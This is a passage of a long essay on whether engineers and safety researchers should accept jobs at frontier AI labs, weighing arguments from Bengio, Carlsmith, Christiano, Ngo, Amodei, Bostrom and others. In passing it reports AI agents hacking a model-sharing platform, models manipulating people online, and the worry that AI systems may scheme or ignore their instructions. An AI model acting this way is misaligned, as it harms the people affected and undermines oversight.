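He also thanks Nielsen and the writer David Chapman for conversations that substantially shaped his views. So three of the people who have argued most carefully for this kind of restraint didn't reach it independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

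### Chapman on the missing good scenarios

In his web book *Better without AI*, Chapman goes further than Matuschak. He writes that people who worry about AI have produced a few dozen reasonably plausible scenarios that end badly and none that end well. He thinks we should shut AI down unless we can find a specific path to a good outcome and gain some confidence in taking it. He worries most about dangers that fall between biased software and human extinction. For example, governments and companies might come to follow AI systems whose decisions their leaders can't understand, until nobody can make enough sense of events to act.

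The number of scenarios is weak evidence of their probability, since most of the people who wrote them were looking for dangers. Chapman's argument about who should bear the burden of proof is stronger. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and patients don't have to prove that it will hurt them. An engineer who took the same view of AI would ask a lab for at least one believable path to a good outcome before joining.

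However, Matuschak took from Chapman the warning that being morally correct in a conformist way can be an excuse for avoiding the chance to do something extraordinarily good, so Chapman didn't push him towards simply abstaining.

### Bengio's letter to lab staff

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He says that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody else would find a fix in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, and says he gave it up only when ChatGPT came out and he saw how far the field had already got.

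Lab staff have reason to check themselves for the same habit, since their salaries and friendships depend on what they conclude. But a belief can be true even if an engineer has a selfish reason to hold it, and people who have resigned also want to believe they chose well.

Much of the letter is about the race to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. American labs argue that China must not get there first, and each lab claims that only it would use the result morally. Bengio had already told Fortune (2026) in January that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. He thinks none of the companies and neither country is prepared to build AI safely.

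If he is right, helping one lab beat another gains nothing, and it does harm if the extra speed makes the other labs hurry too, as Bengio believes it does. He compares the situation to 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would be the first to leave the race.

What he wants lab staff to do is less clear. He says he isn't judging those who stay, and concedes that they have real reasons to, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. He asks them to think honestly about whether to keep contributing to work that could end in catastrophe. Yet he also tells anyone who truly prioritises safety that "it is time for you to leave". The two requests are consistent only if he expects honest reflection to persuade nearly everyone to leave.

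He is also recruiting. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that won't scheme and will respect human safety instructions. He writes that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to this work, but that it lacks time and "people like you". LawZero says its non-profit structure insulates it from market and government pressures, though taking this much money from two governments may make government pressure harder to avoid.

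Bengio's argument may be right even though he has an interest in hiring, and people who leave a lab need somewhere to go. But anyone who takes up his offer should also apply the success test to LawZero, because it is trying to build powerful AI. Bengio told Fortune that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and he has set up a board to help decide whom to work with and how to share the results. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the page for a podcast episode recorded in April 2026, critics think his approach may arrive too late to matter. If they are right, a safety researcher who moved there would have given up a chance to influence the systems that people use.

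### Whether safety jobs make up for the harm

The safety researcher with offer B can say that their job is to make success go well. Remmelt Ellen rejects this defence in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. Ellen thinks safety researchers can't catch up while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Ellen also argues that a visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers and lobby politicians, and that some safety methods make the product more capable. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the charity disagrees, and that a lab job, even outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers.

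Other forum critics have argued against staying inside a lab in order to raise the alarm. They expect labs to share the most sensitive facts only with senior staff, and point out that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so someone waiting for clear proof might wait too long.

Joe Benton had held a job much like offer B. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He left to do the same kind of work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are.

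These arguments give good reason to expect a new recruit to have little influence. That is enough for the engineer to refuse offer A, because a little influence won't offset a large contribution to speed, but it isn't enough for a safety researcher who barely speeds the lab up to refuse. In the earlier example, someone who adds a tenth of a point to the lab's chance of success breaks even by adding just over a hundredth of a point to the chance of a good outcome. The case against offer B therefore depends on showing that safety staff do real damage, by speeding the lab up or by making it look safer than it is. If they don't, their refusal could make things worse. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) raises a related worry, that people who could guide the development of AI will come to see it as a lost cause and not take part.

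### Is the forecast too uncertain to guide a career?

The strongest objection to refusing is that nobody can forecast the harm well enough. Predictions are much less accurate further into the future, and experts often overestimate the dangers of their own field. Many predicted catastrophes never happened. An engineer who turns down offer A might be giving up a good career because of an unreliable prediction.

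But taking the job also depends on a guess. An engineer who has no idea how success would turn out might put the chance of a good outcome at 50 per cent. If a bad outcome would do four times as much harm as a good one would do good, that chance would need to be 80 per cent to justify taking the job, so uncertainty favours refusing. Someone who thinks the possible gain is larger than the possible loss would reach the opposite conclusion from the same odds, so people who are unsure of the odds still need to think about the stakes.

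Nielsen gives three reasons why warnings about superintelligence contain so little detail. If a person can describe a route to disaster, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And those who can think of a plausible route are wisely reluctant to publish it. The lack of a detailed scenario is therefore poor evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger either, since someone whose fears were baseless could give the same reasons. Nielsen agrees that it's reasonable to ask for more than intuition. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, they could say which materials would undergo fission and why.

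A better reply relies on a shorter forecast. The engineer can refuse without knowing what the world will look like in 2060, as long as they believe that labs can't yet reliably control what they are building and that faster training leaves less time to learn how. In 2023 Matuschak had to argue mostly from what he expected to happen. By September 2026 Benton could point to hundreds of OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to Anthropic models that had manipulated people online. These incidents don't prove that success would be bad overall, but they do suggest that the current pace is too fast, which is reason enough to turn down a job that consists of increasing it.

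Refusing is also easier to reverse than joining. If the labs improve, the engineer can apply again next year, but nobody can take back a training method once rivals have copied it. Matuschak saw his own refusal as a policy of deferring the benefits of his work. Waiting makes less sense for someone who thinks the next year or two will decide everything.

### What this position says about the four offers

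The engineer should refuse offer A. The job is to bring success closer, and it comes with little power over what happens afterwards.

The safety researcher should refuse offer B if they can do similar work outside a lab, as Benton could. Bengio's concession allows an exception when the work needs models or information that only the lab has. A researcher who relies on that exception should be able to say why they need the access and what would make them leave.

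Matuschak's commitments rule out offer C, because a robot that can do most household and factory tasks would displace workers directly. Nielsen's argument is much weaker here, since such a robot doesn't discover new weapons. The case for refusing depends on jobs disappearing faster than governments can help the people who lose them. The roboticist could reasonably accept if the robots seem likely to spread slowly, or if there is a serious plan to support those workers.

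Matuschak would probably refuse offer D too, because an army could use the navigation system directly in an attack. But a roboticist who cares only about consequences can't solve the problem by finding a civilian funder, because armies could still use the method if a rescue agency paid for the same research and the roboticist published it. Someone who would regret that has a reason to give up the research topic as well as the grant.

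## The case for joining to improve the outcome

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he was about to start work at Anthropic. He also writes that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future.

His decision is consistent, because some staff can do more good than harm even at a lab that is harmful overall. As the earlier break-even example showed, a safety researcher who barely speeds the lab up can offset that harm by slightly improving how its success turns out.

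### How someone inside could help

Some safety research needs the newest models, which outsiders can't use until a lab releases them, if it ever does. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), adds that lab staff may have more computing power, more information and stronger collaborators. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the start of 2021, expects most effective safety work to happen on systems that are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study serious faults directly (*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, 2023). Access is a good reason to join for someone who wants to test whether a new model deceives the people training it, but it matters much less for a theorist.

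Staff can also try to change what the company does. 80,000 Hours thinks this probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, though it can be a bonus, and says that criticism carries far more weight from a high performer. People who write company policy may have more influence than most. In summer 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous it could be. OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies over the following year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. But a company can weaken its own policy. Critics say Anthropic did so when it narrowed a rule on protecting its models from theft, so that the rule no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to them. Carlsmith hadn't looked into the details and thought the change might have been reasonable, but he took it as a warning about relying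 on voluntary policies.

Another reason to work inside a lab is that it may one day have to decide quickly whether to stop work on a model that seems dangerous. A reader commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI capable of unlimited harm showed concrete signs of wanting to do it. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, since governments and other labs might take the warning seriously or might laugh and carry on. Such a decision depends heavily on who makes it, which is a reason to have careful people on the staff beforehand. But they may wait years and then find that the decision belongs to executives who would lose a fortune by stopping. Carlsmith is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic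 doing the right thing when it would cripple the business.

Insiders can also tell the public what they know. Nolan reported that some of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic backed the warning without leaving. Resigning may reach more people, but it takes planning. A commenter on the forum post *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* said that Coxon had to find an interested journalist and then time the resignation to match the article. Having worked at a lab also helps people get heard later. A researcher who replied to Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) cited Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and went on to warn about the risks, and argued that someone too scrupulous to join OpenAI would have struggled to get noticed.

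However, employers can restrict what staff say. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it or disclose the promise. Before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, he agreed that the company would have to approve what he published about his work there, but that he could write freely about everything else if he made clear he was speaking for himself. The safety researcher should ask for terms at least that good before accepting offer B.

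Finally, someone might join to learn skills they can use elsewhere, as Benton did when he took his experience to METR. 80,000 Hours considers labs among the best places to gain experience for a career in AI safety, and thinks such experience can matter more than immediate impact for someone just starting out. But shares that reward people for staying make it harder to leave, and an independent evaluator may distrust an applicant who still owns some. People's views can also change while they work at a lab. An expert 80,000 Hours consulted has noticed that people at labs tend to think making AI safe will be fairly easy, and suspects social pressure is partly responsible.

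This last reason is the easiest to abuse because it can justify almost any job, including offer A. It also assumes there will be time to use the training later, so it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the next two years will decide everything.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours first published its advice in June 2023, as *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, and substantially revised it in August 2024. Its answer is "it's complicated". It thinks a lab job is the best option for some of its readers, but that some roles could do extreme harm, so it says anyone who takes a lab job must be willing to leave.

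It favours technical safety research, some AI governance work, information security, and jobs designing a company's rules for releasing models safely. It recommends against most other roles, including capability research, sales, fundraising and HR, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. Even HR work indirectly advances capabilities, because a lab that hires engineers faster builds stronger models sooner.

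The charity considers it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress, but it allows exceptions. For example, an unusually responsible company that moves quickly might reduce the danger from careless ones. The charity also says people generally expect fine-tuning and building products to speed up progress less than training larger models does. That is less plausible now, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, owe much of their ability to training that comes after the first stage.

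There are also conditions for the applicant, who should understand the risks, think independently, resist social pressure and be able to afford to quit. The charity advises applicants to keep friends outside the company so they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. It also warns them to watch for changes in their duties, and has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety jobs.

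The charity has clearly become more doubtful about OpenAI since 2023. The current version describes the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in autumn 2023. It also describes how senior safety staff left in spring 2024, after OpenAI reportedly failed to give their team the computing power it had publicly promised, and how the company later tried to end direct control by its non-profit parent. The charity also says there are now many more good alternatives outside the labs, at government institutes, non-profits and universities.

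The charity's comparison of companies mostly describes 2024, so an applicant should check it against recent events. The comparison cites a rating that put Anthropic first for avoiding extreme risks. The charity discloses that Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, which is another reason to check the comparison.

### Eleven experts disagree

Before writing the first version, the charity asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a role that advances capabilities. It chose people it considered well informed and knew had a range of views. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* prints their answers in full.

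Of the eleven replies, four were broadly in favour, three were firmly against, one was sceptical by default, and three said it depends on the work or the person. A hand-picked group this small can't show what experts in general believe, but some of the arguments are good.

The best argument against such roles is that bringing AGI closer takes away time that safety researchers need. One expert supposes that a safety problem would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and that humanity would last only 5 years after inventing AGI. Researchers could solve half the problem in those 5 years, so they would have to solve the other half beforehand, which would take 10 years. The expert makes an exception for capability advances that follow directly from the most urgent safety research and stay private.

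The best argument for joining is that one more person hardly changes the pace of AI progress, but might come to lead a new area of safety research or change how a lab behaves. About 6,000 authors attended the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, so a newcomer would add roughly one part in 6,000. The expert who makes this argument also thinks that engineers outside the safety teams will have to put critical safety ideas into practice, so it helps if some of them already care about safety.

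But this compares an average contribution to speed with an unusually good contribution to safety. Another respondent pointed out that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large share of total progress. The engineer with offer A is probably closer to that group than to the average conference author.

One supporter argues that a capability job at a top-five lab is worth taking if the employee can honestly build enough trust between labs to lower, by about 1 per cent, one lab's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it. A tenth of that might be too little. Nobody can measure trust so precisely, but the supporter adds a sensible rule that people who can't tell whether they are building trust should stay out of capability research.

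The most useful reply for someone choosing between jobs came from an expert who thought you could learn little about whether a project was good or bad from the label "capabilities". This expert worried mainly about work that removes a bottleneck on the way to AGI, and the biggest example given was more efficient training of large models. The expert advised people to avoid such work, even if it would help their careers, unless it has a clear safety benefit or they carefully limit how others use it. Students needn't worry, in the expert's view, because very few of their projects end up mattering much.

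### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. Anthropic hired him to help design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its AI model should behave. Forethought's short profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, describes him as working on it.

He doesn't think any company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have AI systems short of superintelligence solve the safety problem very quickly, under commercial pressure and without being able to learn from the worst mistakes. He believes the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. He sees only one viable justification for trying, which is that somebody else may do it anyway, and he writes that a wiser world would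 stop every company trying, including Anthropic.

He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, partly because a frontier lab can study frightening behaviour in the newest models and share what it finds. He also feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits this comparison can mislead, since the company's staff would be doing something else in that world, which might be more useful.

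But his decision doesn't depend on that judgement. A new employee should assume at first that they will strengthen whatever the organisation already does, good or bad, but a particular job can be an exception. Carlsmith knows people at organisations he considers more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to work there. As he says, this is an intuition about people he knows, so it won't persuade readers who don't share it.

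He also has doubts about the job itself, because most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and better instructions would do little about that. He thinks the work is still worth trying because an obedient system could cause a disaster by following badly written instructions, and because the constitution may affect whether people can use AI to seize power.

One commenter wrote that the essay reads like a complete case for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith overlooked the option of campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith supports global limits on development, but he thinks relying on them alone would be reckless. Many pause proposals are meant to allow more time for safety research, and somebody has to do that research.

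Another reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares that could lose much of their value if he concluded that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he planned to accept the shares for now and promised to keep reconsidering. He wanted to donate some of the money, help his family, and have more freedom himself. His answer is candid, but it doesn't remove the conflict, and the shares will get harder to give up if they rise in value.

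He says he would leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wants, or if he decided joining had been a mistake. He thinks he would most likely leave because he could do better work elsewhere. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if others don't. Readers asked how he would recognise that time, and he doesn't answer this in the essay. This is the biggest weakness in his reasoning, because an employee who hasn't decided what would make them leave can always find a reason to stay another year.

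### Does safety research speed up the race?

The case for offer B assumes that safety work does little to speed the lab up. The best-known test case for that assumption is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Safety researchers worked on this method to make AI do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into products.

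Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and still defends it. He argues that researchers need to put basic methods into practice before they can make progress on harder problems, such as supervising work that people can't easily check. He would "wildly guess" that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not the top 10. He estimates that he sped it up by a few tenths of a per cent, or perhaps a few days. Those figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of three years is about three days.

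He also thinks holding back useful methods could be dangerous. People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would jump once they realised how much was possible. AI researchers call this kind of unused potential an overhang.

Nielsen calls Christiano's essay thoughtful but unconvincing. He describes RLHF as "market-supplied safety", like the work that stops toasters from electrocuting people. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned racial slurs from its users, and the embarrassment gave other companies a commercial reason to prevent a repeat. Nielsen argues that the market provides safety when customers notice the harm quickly and bear the cost themselves, but does badly when the harm is slow or falls on other people, as it would with a new weapon that somebody uses AI to discover. So RLHF helps labs sell models and grow, while the dangers that worry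 him most get closer. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, had already argued that much well-intentioned alignment work has this effect.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a similar objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could use it easily and because people hadn't realised how good the models had become. He also thought the OpenAI team that built it would have done this or something equally good without his work.

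If other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little harm, but it also did little good beyond making the method available sooner. Safety researchers who discount the harm of their work for this reason have to discount its benefits too.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and now thinks safety researchers did a great deal to advance capabilities at all three leading labs. At OpenAI, several of them worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, partly because they hoped it would be more honest. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving helped start the company's first large language model in 2020, then led work on a version trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

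Ngo also cites an OpenAI experiment that counts against Christiano's view that simpler training would have worked nearly as well. People preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only by imitating good examples. The result may exaggerate RLHF's advantage, because the smaller model had been trained to please the same group of people.

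Ngo is particularly critical of arguments about overhangs. He says people would defend speeding up whatever they were working on and assume that something else, usually the supply of chips, would slow progress later. But AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so the supply of chips seems likely to slow progress much less than they assumed.

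His history relies partly on his own memory, and he has withdrawn one of its claims. He doesn't say he is confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, and he can't show how long the labs would have taken without safety researchers. Still, the history suggests that the researchers' combined effect was much larger than the few days Christiano estimated for himself, since some of them also pushed for bigger models. Irving has since moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute. He still thinks the benefits of safety work at labs outweigh the extra speed in many cases, but wrote that he found those arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

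The same dispute now extends to using AI to automate safety research, which Carlsmith considers one of the best remaining hopes. Ngo expects any model that gets better at safety research to get better at capability research too. Someone hired for such a project should therefore assume that it will speed up the lab considerably, and ask what the project will do for safety that an ordinary improvement in the model wouldn't.

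For other safety jobs, a researcher can ask whether the lab would pay for the work even if nobody there worried about a catastrophe. The lab would certainly pay to make a chatbot follow instructions, but it has less commercial reason to look for evidence that it should delay its next model. A researcher who cares about safety is therefore more likely to make a difference by looking for that evidence.

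### Which offers to accept

The engineer should still decline offer A. Even the expert who distrusted the label "capabilities" advised people to avoid work like making training more efficient, and the skills it teaches aren't a good enough reason to do it. An engineer who wants to work at the lab should ask about its safety team before joining, rather than hope to transfer later.

The safety researcher should accept offer B if the project needs the lab's unreleased models and looks for problems that customers wouldn't notice, and if the researcher would be free to speak publicly and could afford to quit. Before starting, they should write down what would make them leave and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

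The case for accepting offer C depends on how much authority the roboticist would have. 80,000 Hours thinks employees have a better chance of becoming a company's conscience when it is small. An early hire at a start-up might get to decide how to secure the robots or which customers to refuse, which would be a good reason to join. An ordinary engineering job wouldn't offer that authority. Even if the roboticist had it, rivals could copy the robot without the safeguards.

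This argument gives the university roboticist little reason to accept offer D, because they would control the research but not what others did with the published method. They should accept only if they can name a safety improvement they would make that would carry over to other people's copies.

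## The case that success would be good

Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic even though he thinks a wiser world would stop the company. Many people who build AI and robots have a simpler reason for doing so. They have imagined their project succeeding and think the result would be good. If they are right, the engineer with offer A has no harm to make up for, because bringing success closer is itself good.

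### A century of medicine in ten years

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who is now the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). These AI systems would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing lab robots or people to run them. He predicts that they would produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

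Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A shortage of talent seems to limit the pace, since a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of capable researchers could pursue them at once. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries ten times as often, but doubts it could make them a hundred times as often, because cells take days to grow and experiments have to be repeated. He also expects clinical trials to get faster, since much of the delay comes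 from measuring the effects of drugs that barely work.

Faster discovery doesn't guarantee that patients get the treatments. In its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project ideas, the think tank IFP shares much of this hope but points out that markets may neglect treatments nobody can patent. IFP cites a list of achievable medical technologies, such as a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year but probably won't exist within five years. An engineer who wants those vaccines might do more good by working on them directly than by making a general model cheaper to train.

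Using Amodei's vision to pass the success test is also problematic, because the vision describes mission success. It is about what happens "if everything goes right", and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) calls it the dream of a civilisation that has already dealt with the risks. His vision gives a good reason to think the possible gain is enormous, but no reason to think technical success would lead to it.

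Amodei comes closer to that question in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in AI at all. Part of his answer was that disaster has no fixed probability, because the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz has a point, because people may fail to make AI safe even if they could, especially during a race.

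In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei still says AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he now calls for slower progress, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk. So a person can think success would be wonderful and still have a reason to decline a job speeding it up.

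### Machines for dull and dangerous work

The hopes for robots are usually more modest. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg describes machines that take over tedious tasks and help an ageing population that is short of nurses. A robot might watch a patient while the nurse takes a nap. People also hope robots will do jobs that injure workers, such as heavy lifting or work underground.

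Goldberg isn't worried about mass unemployment. Robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, he says, but they can't tie a shoe or chop vegetables. At a recent conference in China, about 3,000 people who work in robotics heard a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. About 80 per cent voted no beforehand and 90 per cent afterwards.

The vote doesn't much help the roboticist with offer C, because the success test assumes the project succeeds, and robots that can't chop vegetables are a technical failure. Another argument from the debate applies even if the robots work. Andra Keay, one of the speakers, pointed out that cars put blacksmiths and buggy drivers out of work but created jobs in road building, car factories and motels, and that a century of such inventions has had little lasting effect on American unemployment. That is reassuring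 as long as people can still do some work better or more cheaply than machines. In an essay for the research group Epoch AI on how AGI could push wages below subsistence, Matthew Barnett warned that a technology able to replace workers at every task might break the pattern.

### Life without wages

Barnett later founded a start-up, Mechanize, with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, and they hope to bring that technology about. The company makes realistic tasks for AI models to practise on, with work that software can check. It says in *How to fully automate software engineering* that it wants to relieve a shortage of such tasks and so speed up progress towards "a fully automated economy".

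Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps to less than a person needs to live on. They still expect most people to be far richer, living on investments, property and government payments, because an AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one and multiply output many times over. Rich countries have already raised public social spending from less than 10 per cent of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent now. The founders compare the change to the end of child labour, when machines made families rich enough to send their children to school. They calculate that if the American economy and its tax revenue grew tenfold, everyone could retire at 18 on more than $150,000 a year.

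Paying that sum to roughly 270 million adults would be affordable, costing about $40 trillion, or 13 per cent of an economy ten times the size of today's. It is doubtful, though, that governments could raise the tax revenue. They now raise much of their money by taxing wages, which would hardly exist in this future, so they would have to tax the owners of the machines instead. Barnett and colleagues reply that rich people have less political power than most of us think, or they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago. But so far the rich have needed workers, who can strike, so a century of redistribution is weak evidence about what would happen once machines do the work.

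The founders compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6 per cent of its workforce and can draw minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. Migrants make up the other 94 per cent and aren't eligible for most of these benefits. In the comparison the migrants stand for machines, but a person with no shares and no rich government to support them would also miss out on the benefits. The founders call the risk of destitution small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", but most of the world's people live elsewhere.

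### What a year of delay costs

If success would bring anything like these benefits, it could save people who will die if it is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about human extinction, starts from that figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

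His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose a successful launch ends ageing, so that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. Suppose also that the launch has a chance *x* of killing everybody. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

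which is true whenever *x* is below 97 per cent.

In a second model, researchers can use a delay to make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 2 percentage points. But in the model each person also has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, which lowers their chance of a long life by 2 points (2.5 × 0.8). The two effects almost cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points, while the chance of dying during that year takes only 1.25 points off the chance of a long life. The best delay is then more than nine years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent, low enough to launch in this model.

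These results depend heavily on what Bostrom assumes. If success adds only 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk in the first model falls from 97 per cent to 33 per cent. It also falls to about 44 per cent if people value each future year of life 3 per cent less than the year before. If the risk is 50 per cent and research can't reduce it, that discount alone changes the advice in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* from "launch asap" to "never".

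The best delay also depends on the assumed death rate. A constant rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right life expectancy, but it implies about 560,000 deaths a day. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people's risk is low now and rises late in life. With the real rate, the first year of waiting in the 20 per cent example still gains 2 points but loses only about 0.6, so the best delay is several years instead of eight months.

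Finally, the model counts only people already alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. He also says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. A badly run pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

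If Bostrom had to give practical advice, he would say to move quickly until AGI is possible and then be ready to slow down before deploying it, because researchers learn most about safety from the real system. This is the best argument for offer A, but it works only if somebody does slow down at the end. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that any current lead is a few months.

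Roughly 0.75 per cent of the people alive die each year. So even if success would end all death overnight, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9. To oppose the delay because people would die in the meantime, the engineer has to believe it would lower the risk by less than that. Anyone who agrees with Amodei about what an extra year could achieve should want the delay.

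### Driverless cars, three years later

Nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence, but some evidence about driverless cars is already available. In 2023 Matuschak ruled out working on them because of the jobs they might destroy. He rejected the comparison with the printing press, which also caused great harm. He argued that Gutenberg couldn't have known what would follow, whereas we can foresee some of the damage from driverless cars and prepare for it. For example, governments could tax part of what insurers save on medical bills and use the revenue to support drivers.

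Driverless cars already seem to be safer than human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure people than human drivers do on similar roads. Deaths are harder to judge because American drivers kill roughly one person per 80 million miles, so a fleet has to cover hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can compare the two rates.

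Driverless cars also make mistakes that few people would make. Some have stalled in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo has recalled its software several times. In the most serious case, in October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company paused its driverless rides across the country, while Waymo's cars kept running. Regulators could stop one company without stopping the whole industry. People can still correct mistakes like these after driverless cars succeed, but that may not be possible with a frontier model that has already spread.

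None of this shows that Matuschak was wrong, because he was worried about jobs, which the safety record doesn't measure. Driverless cars are also still too rare to test his worry. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and driverless taxis cover only a tiny fraction of that. Waymo has succeeded technically, but Matuschak was worried about commercial success on a huge scale, which is also when most of the lives would be saved.

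Matuschak didn't compare the lives saved with the jobs lost, but a rough comparison is possible. Nearly 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars replaced all human drivers and prevented four in five of those deaths, they would save more than 30,000 lives a year. They might also displace about 4 million workers. Paying each of those workers $150,000 would cost $600 billion, or about $2 million for each life saved over ten years. The US Department of Transportation values a saved life at more than $10 million when it evaluates safety rules. On these figures, society should build the cars and pay the drivers, which is close to what Matuschak wanted. His refusal makes sense if he expects that the drivers will never be paid, though even then 4 million lost jobs have to be weighed against more than 300,000 deaths a decade.

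The case also shows a limit of judging success in advance. People who imagined safer roads could check their forecast only because other engineers took the jobs that Matuschak would have declined. Those engineers could test the cars first on a few streets, where a mistake would have hurt only a few people.

### Who gains, who decides and who gets paid

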